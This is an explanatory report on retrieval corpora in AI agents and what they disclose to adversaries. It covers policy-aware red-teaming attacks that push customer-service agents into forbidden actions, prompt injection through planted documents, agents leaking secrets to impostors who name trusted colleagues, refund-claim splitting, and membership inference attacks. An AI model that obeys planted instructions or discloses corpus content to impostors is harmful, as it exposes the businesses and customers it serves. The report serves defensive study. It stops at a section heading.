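# Retrieval corpora in AI agents: what they add to competence and what they disclose to adversaries

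## What is a retrieval corpus and how does an agent use it?

A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents or records that an AI system searches while it works. Many companies call it a knowledge base. It holds material that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) could not have picked up in training, such as a firm's internal policies, its customer files or last week's price list. Engineers call it retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, when a system gives the model passages from the corpus along with the question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to a 2020 paper from Facebook's AI researchers.

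The main alternative to a retrieval corpus is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the documents. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, write that developers often cannot or will not do this because it requires access to the model's internal parameters, its cost grows with the amount of data, and it can damage abilities the model already had. A corpus avoids these problems. When someone edits a document, the system indexes the new version, and the next answer can draw on it.

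An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps, including searches and calls to other software, to complete a task. The corpus holds the rules and instructions the agent acts on, as well as facts for it to repeat.

### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. The simplest method gives each chunk a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets neighbouring chunks overlap. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* documentation gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk with an overlap of 400, so a new chunk starts every 400 tokens and most sentences in a long document appear in two chunks. Mu and colleagues point out that large chunks blur the central idea of a passage, while small ones break up text that only makes sense together. A badly placed split can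 leave a rule in one chunk and its exception in the next.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's file-search tool for developers uses 256 numbers per embedding by default. The system stores the embeddings in an index that links each one to the original text.

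When a query arrives, the same model embeds it, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose embeddings lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the step as

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

where q is the query, D is a corpus of N items, E is the embedding model and σ is a measure of similarity. A common choice for σ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows: it equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The retriever scores every item and returns the k best. Some systems add a similarity cut-off, a lowest score at which a chunk may come back at all. Without one, the retriever returns k chunks for any query whatever, including one that has nothing to do with the corpus.

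Matching by meaning is less reliable for rare strings. Tang and colleagues note that keyword matching is often safer for identifiers, proper names and code snippets, so many systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings. OpenAI's tool does this, and it also rewrites the query, splits a complicated one into several, reorders the results and passes on at most 20 chunks by default. At 800 tokens per chunk, that is up to 16,000 tokens of source text.

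Finally, the system places the chunks in the prompt, next to the question and the developer's standing instructions, and the model writes an answer. The model receives the full text of those chunks, while the user sees only the reply. An outside user can therefore learn about the corpus only from that reply or from something else the system visibly does.

### What an agent adds

Early RAG systems usually searched once per question. *ITER* (2026) credits three later systems, WebGPT, ReAct and IRCoT, with turning search into an action that the model can repeat after examining the results. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed pipelines by who controls the process. In an agent, the model decides while working whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. A designer can also write a loop into a fixed pipeline, so repeated searching alone does not make a system an agent.

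*Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about what information is still missing, writes a search query, and receives passages in its context. The model repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough information, then answers.

Most agents have several tools, so on each turn the agent also has to choose among them. Each tool comes with a short description that gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a legal assistant with one tool for searching cases and another for searching statutes. A user asks for prior cases involving a company's tax dispute. The agent first calls the case tool with the query "Acme's tax dispute" and a limit of five results. It then calls the statute tool with the query "prior tax dispute" and the jurisdiction set to federal,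 and writes its answer. The agent composed both queries itself, and it could have dropped or reworded any detail of the user's request.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's work can depend on its corpus. It tests a customer-support agent for an imaginary bank with 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent must search for a tool's name and arguments before using it. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

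Without the corpus, models passed about 2% of tasks on average, and those passes came from two tasks that check whether the agent avoids inventing an answer. With search, they averaged between 17% and 19%. When Shi and colleagues gave them exactly the right documents, the average rose to 32%. The corpus was therefore nearly indispensable, but most of the difficulty lay in applying the documents. GPT-5.2 passed about 12% of tasks with all 698 documents pasted into the prompt and roughly twice as many with search. These scores date from March 2026, and models have improved since. At the start of December, the leading model on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 51.3%.

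The number of searches varies between models. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a later account from the company behind the test, reports that GPT-5.2 made 19.4 searches per task, while its successor GPT-5.5 made only 9.1 and had a higher pass rate. The stronger models wrote more exact queries. They also kept searching as the conversation changed. For instance, when a customer grew angry, they looked up the rules for transferring the customer to a human. What a person says mid-conversation can therefore lead an agent to retrieve documents that it would not have retrieved from the opening request alone.

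### Documents, records, skills and memories

An agent usually has access to databases as well as a document collection, and the two have fairly distinct roles. In the imaginary bank, the database holds the state of each account, and the documents hold the rules for acting on that state. The agent fetches a database record by an exact key, such as an order number, or by a filter, but it finds a policy by describing what the policy is about. A company may store past cases as rows in a table, or index them as text so that the agent can find similar ones.

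A skill is a reusable package of instructions, tool-use rules and domain knowledge that an agent loads for a kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as having a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which the agent calls it. In that paper's account, a tool performs a single operation and has no such logic. Anthropic introduced the best-known skill format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard two months later. A skill in this format is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, the agent loads the name and description of every skill when it starts up, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and opens the other files as needed. The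 model therefore always has a short summary of each skill in its context, while a chunk of the corpus is added only if a search returns it.

Stored memories are what an agent keeps from its own earlier work, such as a customer's preferences or notes on a finished task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish these records of what happened from skills, which specify how to act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memories from a corpus by origin, since people maintain a corpus from outside while memories come from the agent's own interactions, but it notes large grey areas. If a support agent writes a summary of each closed case and later searches those summaries, they are memories by origin and a retrieval corpus by use. Use matters more for disclosure, because a search can bring text into an answer regardless of who wrote it.

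### A refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests by chat. The agent's corpus has 10,000 chunks.

| Part of the corpus | Chunks | Example of what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public refund policy | 100 | Customers may return faulty goods within 30 days |
| Internal procedures | 880 | The agent may approve a refund of up to $200; a member of staff reviews anything larger |
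| Past cases | 9,000 | A kettle arrived cracked, the customer sent a photograph, the shop paid $90 |
| Refund tool's action format | 20 | `issue_refund(order_id, amount, reason)`, with a list of permitted reasons |

The $200 limit is a decision threshold, a value in a rule at which the agent's treatment of a case changes. The retriever's similarity cut-off is a separate threshold that concerns how well a chunk matches a query. The action format is the tool name, arguments and permitted values that make a tool call valid. Order records are stored outside the corpus, in a database that the agent can query by order number.

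Suppose a customer writes that a $140 pair of headphones arrived with one side dead, and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order and finds that the shop delivered it six days ago. It searches the corpus for the rule on faulty goods and finds the 30-day policy. It then searches for approval limits and finds the internal procedure, which sets a limit above $140. The agent is unsure which reason to record, so it looks for similar cases and sees that staff filed a dead speaker under "defective" and kept "damaged in transit" for broken casings. Finally, it searches for the action format. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the order number, the amount and the reason "defective", and tells the customer to expect $140 within five working days.

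If each search returned five chunks, the agent read at most 20 of the 10,000, or 0.2% of the corpus. Almost none of that text reached the customer. The reply did not mention a $200 limit, a list of reasons or other people's kettles. But all the retrieved text was in the model's context when it wrote the reply, and a different question might have led the model to disclose some of it.

### Dual-use documents

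A document in the corpus is dual-use when it helps both the agent do its task and an adversary plan. For example, the refund agent must know when to pass a case to a human, and someone preparing false claims would want the same information.

A more detailed example is the imaginary bank's internal protocol for customers who want to close a credit card. The agent must check for a closure attempt within the past year and ask for the customer's reason. If the reason is the annual fee and the customer has held the card for at least two years, the agent must offer a year without the fee. In their script for a simulated customer in this position, Shi and colleagues forbid the customer to ask for the waiver because the customer does not know it exists. Someone who had read the protocol would know about the waiver, which complaint to voice, and how long to wait before trying again. The agent needs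 all these details to do its job properly, so the bank cannot simply remove them.

Some documents in the corpus are more dual-use than others. The public refund policy gives an adversary nothing that isn't already on the shop's website, and the value of an internal procedure to an attacker depends on what other safeguards are in place. Past cases carry an additional risk because they may contain personal details, and disclosing those does harm even if nobody acts on them.

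### Adversaries by access

How much an adversary can get from the corpus depends heavily on their level of access. An outside user has the least, known as black-box access, and can only send queries and read final answers. Zang and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who cannot see which tool the agent chose, what arguments it wrote or what the tool returned. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot see match scores or document identifiers. It does assume the attacker knows roughly what the corpus is about, which is reasonable because product pages usually reveal this. Anyone with a customer account has black-box access to the refund agent.

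An employee with partial access rights can often query an internal version of the same agent. Suppose a warehouse worker may use the shop's assistant but may not open the refund procedures. If the assistant searches with its own, wider permissions, the worker can get at the procedures by asking. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and others in which Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

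Someone who obtains the stored index, through a stolen backup or a badly secured database, can read any chunk text it includes without going through the agent. An index that holds only embeddings is still a risk because, as Mu and colleagues explain, an embedding inversion attack reconstructs the original text from the embeddings.

The remaining adversary can write text that the agent reads, which requires little privilege. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) counts anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload a document. At the shop, a customer may qualify if complaints go into the file of past cases. This adversary can hide instructions in a document, such as an instruction to reveal other text in the model's context, and the model may obey them once a search returns the document. Planting false documents to make the agent give wrong answers is an attack on the corpus's integrity, which is a separate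 problem from the disclosure discussed here.

These positions can overlap. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies adversaries by what they already know as well as by what they can access. A former employee of the shop who remembers that a limit exists, but not the figure, has the same black-box access as any other customer but a much better idea of what to ask.

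## What does the corpus tell an adversary, and how much does knowing it help?

The former employee who half remembers the refund limit is missing only one number. Other adversaries want different information, and the refund agent's corpus holds at least five kinds that could help them.

| Kind of information | Use to the agent | Use to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows | Set out what to check, and in what order, before paying | Show what evidence a claim needs and which facts nobody checks |
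| Decision thresholds | Settle which claims the agent may approve alone | Show how large a claim can be before a person looks at it |
| Exceptions and escalation routes | Cover unusual cases and tell the agent when to call in staff | Show which circumstances relax a rule and who can override it |
| Action formats | Let the agent make a valid tool call | Show which actions are possible and which values the tool accepts |
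| Names and identifiers | Connect a case to the right customer, order or colleague | Make a false message or a false identity more convincing |

A workflow is useful to an adversary partly because of what it leaves out. If the shop's procedure requires a photograph only when an item cost more than $50, a reader learns that they can report a $45 lamp as broken without being asked for evidence.

A decision threshold can be an amount of money, a count or a length of time. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) contains fraud tests for the imaginary bank that Shi and colleagues created, and ten of those tests each depend on one precise rule. They include a cash-machine limit $10 over the cap, a customer whose number of disputes is exactly at the cap, and a change of role that is still inside a 48-hour delay.

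Knowing an exception can help an adversary more than knowing a threshold, because an exception may mean that a rule doesn't apply at all. The bank's waiver of the annual card fee is an example, and the bank cannot check the reason a customer gives for leaving.

Knowing the format of an agent's actions is of little help to a customer with black-box access, who cannot call `issue_refund` directly and learns little from its list of arguments beyond what to ask for. The format is more useful to someone who can plant text for the agent to read, because planted instructions work better when they fit the target system. In tests on simulated coding agents, *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average when the attacker lacked the agent's internal prompt (its developer's standing instructions) and 71% of the time when the attacker had a related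 internal prompt.

Names and identifiers mostly make an adversary's message more credible. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) found that planted messages succeeded 16.8% of the time when they correctly named the user and the model, and 12.7% otherwise. Messages built on this kind of template rarely succeed against newer models. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports success rates between 0.4% and 5.0% on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

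Names may still help an attacker pose as someone the agent trusts. In eight test cases in *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent leaked all 40 planted secrets when its workspace identified colleagues by name, but only 19 of 40 when the workspace gave role titles instead. This suggests that the agent used familiar names to decide whom to trust. However, the experiment did not vary what the attacker knew, so it did not directly test whether a staff list helps an impostor.

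Personal details can also work as credentials. The bank in FraudBench verifies a caller who gives two out of four details correctly, so a record of a past case that contained two of them would let an adversary pass as that customer. A skill often combines a workflow, its exceptions and its action formats in a single file, which makes the whole file worth stealing.

### Splitting a claim

The value of a threshold to an adversary depends on what happens when someone tries to stay under it. Suppose a shop's agent can approve refunds of up to $200 alone, and a customer falsely claims that a $600 camera kit arrived broken. A member of staff would review a single claim for the whole kit. A customer who knows the limit can instead file three $200 claims, for the camera, the lens and the flash, and take $600 from the shop without review. In general, if T is the largest refund the agent may approve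 alone, n claims of that size bring in nT without review.

Now suppose the refund tool adds up the customer's refunds from the past 90 days and requires staff approval before the total can exceed a second limit, L. The most the customer can get without review falls to the smaller of nT and L. If L is also $200, the first claim goes through and the second goes to staff. The customer gains nothing by splitting the claim, even if the shop publishes both limits on its website.

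Knowing the rule still helps a fraudster, who will ask for $200 and probably get it, while one who doesn't know it may ask for $600 and face a reviewer. Someone with m accounts can also collect up to m × L, so the shop has to track the total by something that is harder to get many of than email addresses, such as payment cards or delivery addresses. The rule also means that an honest customer who really did receive three broken parcels has to wait.

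The limit is more reliable if a tool enforces it than if the corpus tells the agent to. An instruction in the corpus to check the customer's total works only if the agent retrieves and follows it, while a tool that calculates the total itself will block requests over the limit regardless of what the agent has been told.

Real shops use rules much like these. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers about customers who use AI to fake pictures of damaged goods. Chinese platforms automatically approve refund requests that meet criteria such as a price threshold or certain keywords. The researchers report a threshold of 20 yuan (under $3) and manual review for accounts that request refunds abnormally often, which works roughly like a cumulative limit. They also note that people distribute refund-fraud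 software through messaging platforms, so fraudsters need not work out for themselves which claims get through.

Banking provides the best-documented precedent. For decades, US Treasury regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act have required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Because the threshold is public, some customers split their cash into smaller deposits to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. Congress made structuring a federal crime in 1986 (31 U.S.C. § 5324). The offence is evading the report, so it applies even if the customer earned the money legally.

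The Treasury's regulations also require a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Deposits spread over a week escape that rule, but banks must also report suspicious patterns, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about these reports. The government thus publishes the threshold and relies on aggregation, punishment and confidential reports to enforce it.

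An agent that serves bank customers would have to recognise the same pattern. Pai and Xian put structuring in a group of nine tests on money mules, people who move criminal funds through their own accounts. All four agents they tested did worst on this group, each handling only one or two of the nine tests safely.

### Measuring the value of the policy

Structuring shows that people exploit a limit once they know it, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raises their chances against an AI agent. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) at IBM made the most direct attempt to measure this in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They built an automated attacker called CRAFT, which plays a customer who has read the agent's policy and wants something the policy forbids. One component picks out the parts of the policy relevant to the request, others plan the conversation, and a final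 one conducts it and adapts to the agent's replies.

CRAFT was tested on τ-break, a benchmark adapted from an older set of customer-service tasks, τ-bench. For the airline tasks, an agent with no policy handled all 50 of the original requests, and its actions were compared with the correct ones. Inspecting the differences by hand yielded 20 tasks in which doing what the customer asked would break a rule. The 30 retail tasks came from adding a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, along with a tool for doing so.

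CRAFT made four attempts at each task. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the specific forbidden action; merely confusing the agent so that it failed to help did not count.

The table gives the airline results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as both attacker and agent.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Tasks with at least one success in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 70.0% | 17 of 20 |
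| CRAFT without the policy-analysis component | 55.0% | 15 of 20 |
| CRAFT without the main planning component | 46.6% | 12 of 20 |
| Non-strategic user, with neither policy nor plan | 42.5% | 12 of 20 |

Policy analysis therefore added 15 points to the success rate, but this estimate is very uncertain. It compares 56 successes with 44, each out of 80 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 15 points either way, as large as the gap itself.

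The attempts were not independent, because some tasks were much easier than others. The success rates that Nakash and colleagues give for one, two, three and four attempts imply that full CRAFT succeeded on every attempt at 11 tasks and failed every attempt at three. If we treat the 20 tasks as the independent units, the margin of error grows to about 24 points. Both versions faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might narrow it again. Even so, the result is only suggestive. The 27.5-point gap between full CRAFT and the non-strategic user is better supported, but it combines the effects of knowing the policy and planning.

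Planning seems to have mattered more than policy analysis. Without its main planning component, CRAFT lost 23 points and did little better than the non-strategic user, although it still had the policy analysis. Without the policy analysis, it lost 15. Together, the losses exceed the gap between CRAFT and the non-strategic user, so policy analysis probably improves a plan but helps little without one. General-purpose attacks that did not use the policy succeeded between 35.0% and 50.0% of the time.

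The advantage also varied with the models. Across 25 pairings of attacker and agent, CRAFT averaged 61.1% and the non-strategic user averaged 46.7%. When GPT-4o attacked an agent running on DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT's advantage was just over one percentage point.

The retail results were very different from the airline ones. With GPT-4o as both user and agent, CRAFT succeeded in three of 120 attempts (2.5%), and the non-strategic user never did. But the same attack succeeded between 15.8% and 31.7% of the time against agents running on the other four models, and the retail tasks differ from the airline ones in more than their demand for proof of identity. The low GPT-4o rate therefore doesn't establish that knowing a rule is nearly useless when the rule requires such proof.

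Nakash and colleagues gave CRAFT the complete policy, which favours the attacker. They acknowledge that a real attacker may not have this access where a company keeps its policy private. An outsider who has pieced together a few rules from the agent's answers would know less. In related attacks, partial knowledge can still be enough to get planted text retrieved. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested planted documents containing some of the words of a user's future query. With about 20% of the significant words in a long query, the planted text reached the top ten results 39.5% of the time, and with about 40% it did so 89.5% of the time. These figures cover only retrieval and knowledge of queries, so they do not show how much of a policy an attacker would need.

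Another weakness in the evidence is that the customers are simulated. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), people played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and behaved differently from simulated customers. The paper also notes that later audits found faulty tasks and scoring in that version of the benchmark. Human fraudsters may succeed more or less often than CRAFT did.

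### Newer agents, and attackers who have not read the policy

CRAFT did much worse in a more recent test. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded in 20.0% of trials against an agent with no added safeguards. Two programs that check the agent's conduct against the policy reduced this to 12.5% and 8.7%. The lower rate is for Kang, Yu and Hwang's own program. All three rates are for the full attack, so they don't show how much of the remaining success comes from knowing the policy.

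*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against simulated customers who never see the shop's policy, the agent's instructions or its list of tools, and have to find the boundaries through conversation. Each customer has a detailed story and a prepared sequence of approaches. The agents' failure rate in these conversations ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3.

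This failure rate is not directly comparable with CRAFT's success rate because it also includes conversations in which the agent refused the forbidden request but then failed to complete a legitimate one. The prepared customers had one advantage over an ordinary stranger, since researchers had written each story around an outcome they knew the policy would forbid.

The comparison within the benchmark is more informative. When the simulated customer had the same goal and facts but no prepared approach, the failure rate averaged about 20% across the six models, against 39% with preparation. Preparation nearly doubled the rate without any access to the policy. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not test attackers who had both preparation and the policy, so their data don't show what the policy would have added. Still, this increase and the CRAFT result together suggest that a company should not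 expect much protection from keeping its policy private if its agent fails against well-prepared attackers who haven't seen it.

Hiding the policy from the agent as well would probably make things worse. In FraudBench, Pai and Xian tested four agents on 107 attempted frauds, and the agents handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of them safely. For most of these runs, the researchers set up the search tool to return the right policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the documents itself among all 698, the share it handled safely fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. An agent that cannot find a rule is less likely to refuse a request that breaks it, so the documents a fraudster would most like to read also help the agent refuse fraud.

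FraudBench, written by employees of the software company LeanMCP, describes these results as preliminary. Each test was run only once, and a language model graded the conversations. The tests did not yet include honest customers, so an agent that refused everyone might have scored well.

### The dispute over secrecy

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key stays secret. The reasoning behind what became known as Kerckhoffs's principle is that a key is short, differs from user to user and is easy to replace, whereas a design is known to many people, is hard to change and may leak without its owner noticing.

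By that standard, the shop's $200 limit would make a very poor key. It is the same for every customer, and everyone who has worked on refunds knows it. Even if the corpus never leaks, a fraudster could find the limit by submitting claims and noting which ones go to a human. If the limit is a multiple of $10 and no higher than $1,000, there are 100 possibilities, and each claim can rule out about half of those remaining, so seven claims are enough. An order number or an account login is much closer to what Kerckhoffs meant by a key, since it belongs to one customer and the shop can change it.

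The opposing argument is that secrecy raises the attacker's costs. A fraud is worth attempting if pG > c, where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost, including the risk of getting caught. Finding the limit in seven claims means making purchases, waiting for decisions and risking detection by any system that counts refund requests. Many people who would file a false $200 claim if they knew it would pass will not go to that trouble. On this view, secrecy can be worthwhile even if it is temporary and doesn't stop everyone.

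The strength of this second argument depends on whether the rule is backed by a check. A cumulative limit works even when customers know about it. So does random review of small claims, because a customer who knows that the shop reviews one claim in twenty still doesn't know which one. But some rules depend on things a company cannot verify, such as a customer's reason for closing an account. Once such a rule is public, anyone can give a reason that qualifies, and the company may have no other check to use instead, so secrecy might provide most of the protection.

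Secrecy also has drawbacks. A customer who qualifies for a bank's fee waiver but has never heard of it pays the fee. An agent that must conceal its rules will have difficulty explaining a refusal. A company that believes its limits are secret has less reason to build the checks that would make secrecy unnecessary.

Some researchers publish their findings but withhold certain details. Nakash and colleagues justify publishing theirs by arguing against "security through obscurity", citing established security guidelines. In the same passage, they say they will remove the attack's implementation details from the public release and share them on request with parties it may affect. Pai and Xian published their tests but left out any real institution's controls. Neither choice contradicts Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what a system's security should depend on and does not require anyone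 to publish everything.

The principle suggests that the owner of a corpus can test each document by asking whether the loss would be tolerable if a competent fraudster had read it. The internal procedures pass once a cumulative limit is in place, but past cases with customers' details do not, because no refund rule can undo their disclosure.

### A design that assumes the adversary has read everything

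In *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), Cherubin and Paverd, two security researchers at Microsoft, apply the principle literally and describe how to build a question-answering system on the assumption that the adversary knows every document in the corpus. The adversary wants to take control of the language model, either to make it produce something embarrassing to the company or binding on it, or to use it for unrelated work at the company's expense.

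In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads the user's message and may follow instructions in it. Highlight & Summarize divides the work between two components. The highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages. The summarizer receives only those passages, not the user's message, then guesses what question they answer and writes the reply. Between the two, ordinary software checks that every passage is a continuous, word-for-word extract from a document, that no two passages overlap, and that each meets a minimum word count.

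The mathematical argument for the design bounds the number of outputs a user can control. Cherubin and Paverd say that a user controls an output if some prompt produces it with probability at least β. The probabilities of all the outputs to one prompt sum to 1, so at most 1/β outputs can each have probability β or more. If there are P possible prompts, the user can therefore control at most P/β outputs.

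In ordinary RAG, P is very large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. The summarizer can receive only extracts from the documents, and a document of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 contiguous extracts of any length. For a document of N tokens, a vocabulary of V and prompts of up to K tokens, the design shrinks the set of outputs under the user's control to a fraction on the order of KN/Vᴷ of its original size. This assumes that the number of outputs a user could steer the undefended model to is at least proportional to the number of possible prompts.

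The result limits how many outputs an attacker can choose from, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them are harmless. An attacker who knows the documents might try to make the highlighter select single words that together form a new sentence. The minimum passage length is meant to prevent this, and five words is enough in Cherubin and Paverd's example. The owner can also search the corpus in advance for extracts that would cause trouble, which is far easier than anticipating every message a user might write.

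The researchers tested Highlight & Summarize with 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier public hacking contest. The goal was to make the model call an email tool that users should not control. The prompts succeeded 81% of the time against ordinary RAG and never against Highlight & Summarize. When the researchers also gave the highlighter access to the tool, 93% of the prompts worked. The highlighter, which reads the user's message, is thus as easy to manipulate as any other model, and the design is secure because the highlighter normally cannot call the tool.

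Highlight & Summarize was about as accurate as ordinary RAG. Its most accurate version answered 95% of questions correctly in one dataset, against 94% for ordinary RAG, and 89% against 86% in another. About a tenth of the questions in the first dataset had no answer in the document provided. Ordinary RAG did poorly on these, declining to answer only 24%, but the most accurate version of Highlight & Summarize did worse, declining only 1%.

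A refund agent could use Highlight & Summarize to answer questions about the returns policy, but not to pay refunds. Paying a refund requires a component that can read the customer's story, decide whether it meets the rules and fill in an amount, and the design removes that ability. It also doesn't stop a fraudster who knows the limit and asks for $200, because that request contains no instruction to block. Cherubin and Paverd exclude preventing document theft from their aims, so a user who asks about the approval limit may receive a clear and accurate summary of it if the retriever can reach the internal procedures.

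## Can an outsider find out whether a document is in the corpus?

In a membership inference attack, an outsider who already has a document tries to find out whether a company's corpus also contains it. The attacker sends queries about the document, computes a score from the answers, and concludes that the document is present if the score reaches a threshold.

The name "membership inference" comes from an older attack on training data, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given text. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, but attacks relying on this typically fail on large language models, as Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) note in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A retrieval corpus gives a clearer signal because the system puts the document itself in the model's prompt. The signal also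 disappears once the company removes the document from the index, whereas removing a text's influence from a trained model is difficult.

A positive result shows only that the document is in the corpus, but that fact may itself be secret. If a clinic's assistant can retrieve someone's medical record, that person was probably a patient there. A contract in a firm's corpus reveals a business relationship, and an incident report shows that the firm knew about an accident. At the refund shop, a former employee who kept a copy of the internal procedures could find out whether the shop still uses them. The attacker needs most or all of the text to write the queries, so this attack differs from reconstructing a document they have never seen.

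### Signals in the answers

In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) tested one of the earliest attacks, pasting the candidate text into a query and asking the model whether that text appeared in the context. The pasted text helped the retriever find the document, and the model's yes or no answer indicated whether it was in the corpus. Small changes to the developer's instructions could reduce the attack's success to roughly chance.

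Another attack from 2024, S²MIA, sent the first half of a document and measured how similar the answer was to the original. Similarity can mislead because an answer may be on the right topic without using the document. In an example from *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one sentence in an answer had a similarity of 0.72 to a paper on flame retardants, although it only said that the passages lacked the necessary detail. The opposite error is also possible, because "500mg twice daily" and "1g per day" share few words but describe the same dose.

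Liu, Zhang and Long (2024), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, hid some of a document's words and asked the system to fill them in. The more words it recovered, the more likely the document was to be in its corpus. But a query full of blanks doesn't look like a customer's question. When Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect suspicious queries, it caught 93% of these masked queries.

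Their own method, the Interrogation Attack, asks questions that look ordinary. A language model reads the candidate document and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that should be hard to answer without it. Each query begins with a short description of the document's topic, to help the retriever find it. A second model, which has the document, supplies the correct answers. The score is

S = (1/n) Σ ( [rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ [rᵢ = "I don't know"] )

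where n is the number of questions, rᵢ is the system's answer to question i, gᵢ is the correct answer and λ is a penalty for not knowing. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Suppose λ is 0.5. A system that gets 26 of the 30 questions right and twice says it doesn't know scores (26 − 1)/30, or 0.83. A system that gets 9 right and says 18 times that it doesn't know scores zero. The attacker sets the pass mark using similar documents that they know are absent. GPT-4o flagged only 1.2% of these queries, and the attack cost less than two cents per document.

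In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) turn the questions into an exam with fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and multiple-choice items. They prefer to ask about details that are hard to guess, such as numbers, thresholds and rules that link a condition to an action. The standard exam has 28 questions, and a document counts as present if the system scores at least 62.2 out of 100. Internal procedures contain many such details, so they are good targets for this method.

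A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker little information, so the Interrogation Attack needs many questions. Nguyen and colleagues' attack, MEntA, asks five open questions about different parts of the document. It splits each answer into separate statements, and a small language model judges whether the document entails any of them, meaning that the statement follows from what the document says. The score is

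M = (1/n) Σ (Eᵢ − Uᵢ)

where Eᵢ is 1 if the document entails at least one statement in answer i, and Uᵢ is 1 if the system says it doesn't know. The score can range from −1 to 1. The attacker chooses a pass mark on a separate set of documents and declares the candidate present if M is above it.

Five questions can be enough if each one distinguishes well between the document being present and absent. Suppose an answer contains an entailed statement (a hit) 80% of the time when the document is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. Each hit multiplies the odds of presence by four, and each miss divides them by four, so four hits and one miss multiply the odds by 64. Nguyen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that counting hits is the best possible test under these conditions. Their proof assumes that the answers are independent, which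 is doubtful when one similar document could supply several of them.

In *DCMI*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025) try to cancel out the influence of similar documents. They quote the candidate text in a query and ask whether it is right. They then ask again with about 6% of the words changed, usually by replacing adjectives or adverbs with their opposites. Suppose the candidate is an accident report that says a forklift was moving slowly when it hit the upper shelf. The altered version might say it was moving quickly when it hit the lower shelf. A system with the report should accept the first version and reject the second, while a system with only other accident reports is likely to respond similarly to both.

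If the attacker can see the probability that the model gives to the word "yes", they declare the document present when

P(yes | original) − P(yes | altered) > γ

where γ is the pass mark. With black-box access, they declare it present only if the system says yes to the original and no to the altered version.

In *BudgetLeak*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) vary the permitted length of the answer. They ask the same question 14 times, raising the limit from 10 tokens to 270, and measure how closely each reply matches the answer in the candidate document. As the limit rises, the match improves faster if the document is in the corpus than if it is absent, because the model can draw on the text. In one version of the attack, the attacker builds a replica of the target system from similar documents and trains a classifier on these patterns. In another version, which needs no replica, the attacker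 sorts the candidates into two groups and assumes that the group with the better answers is in the corpus.

### How often the tests are right

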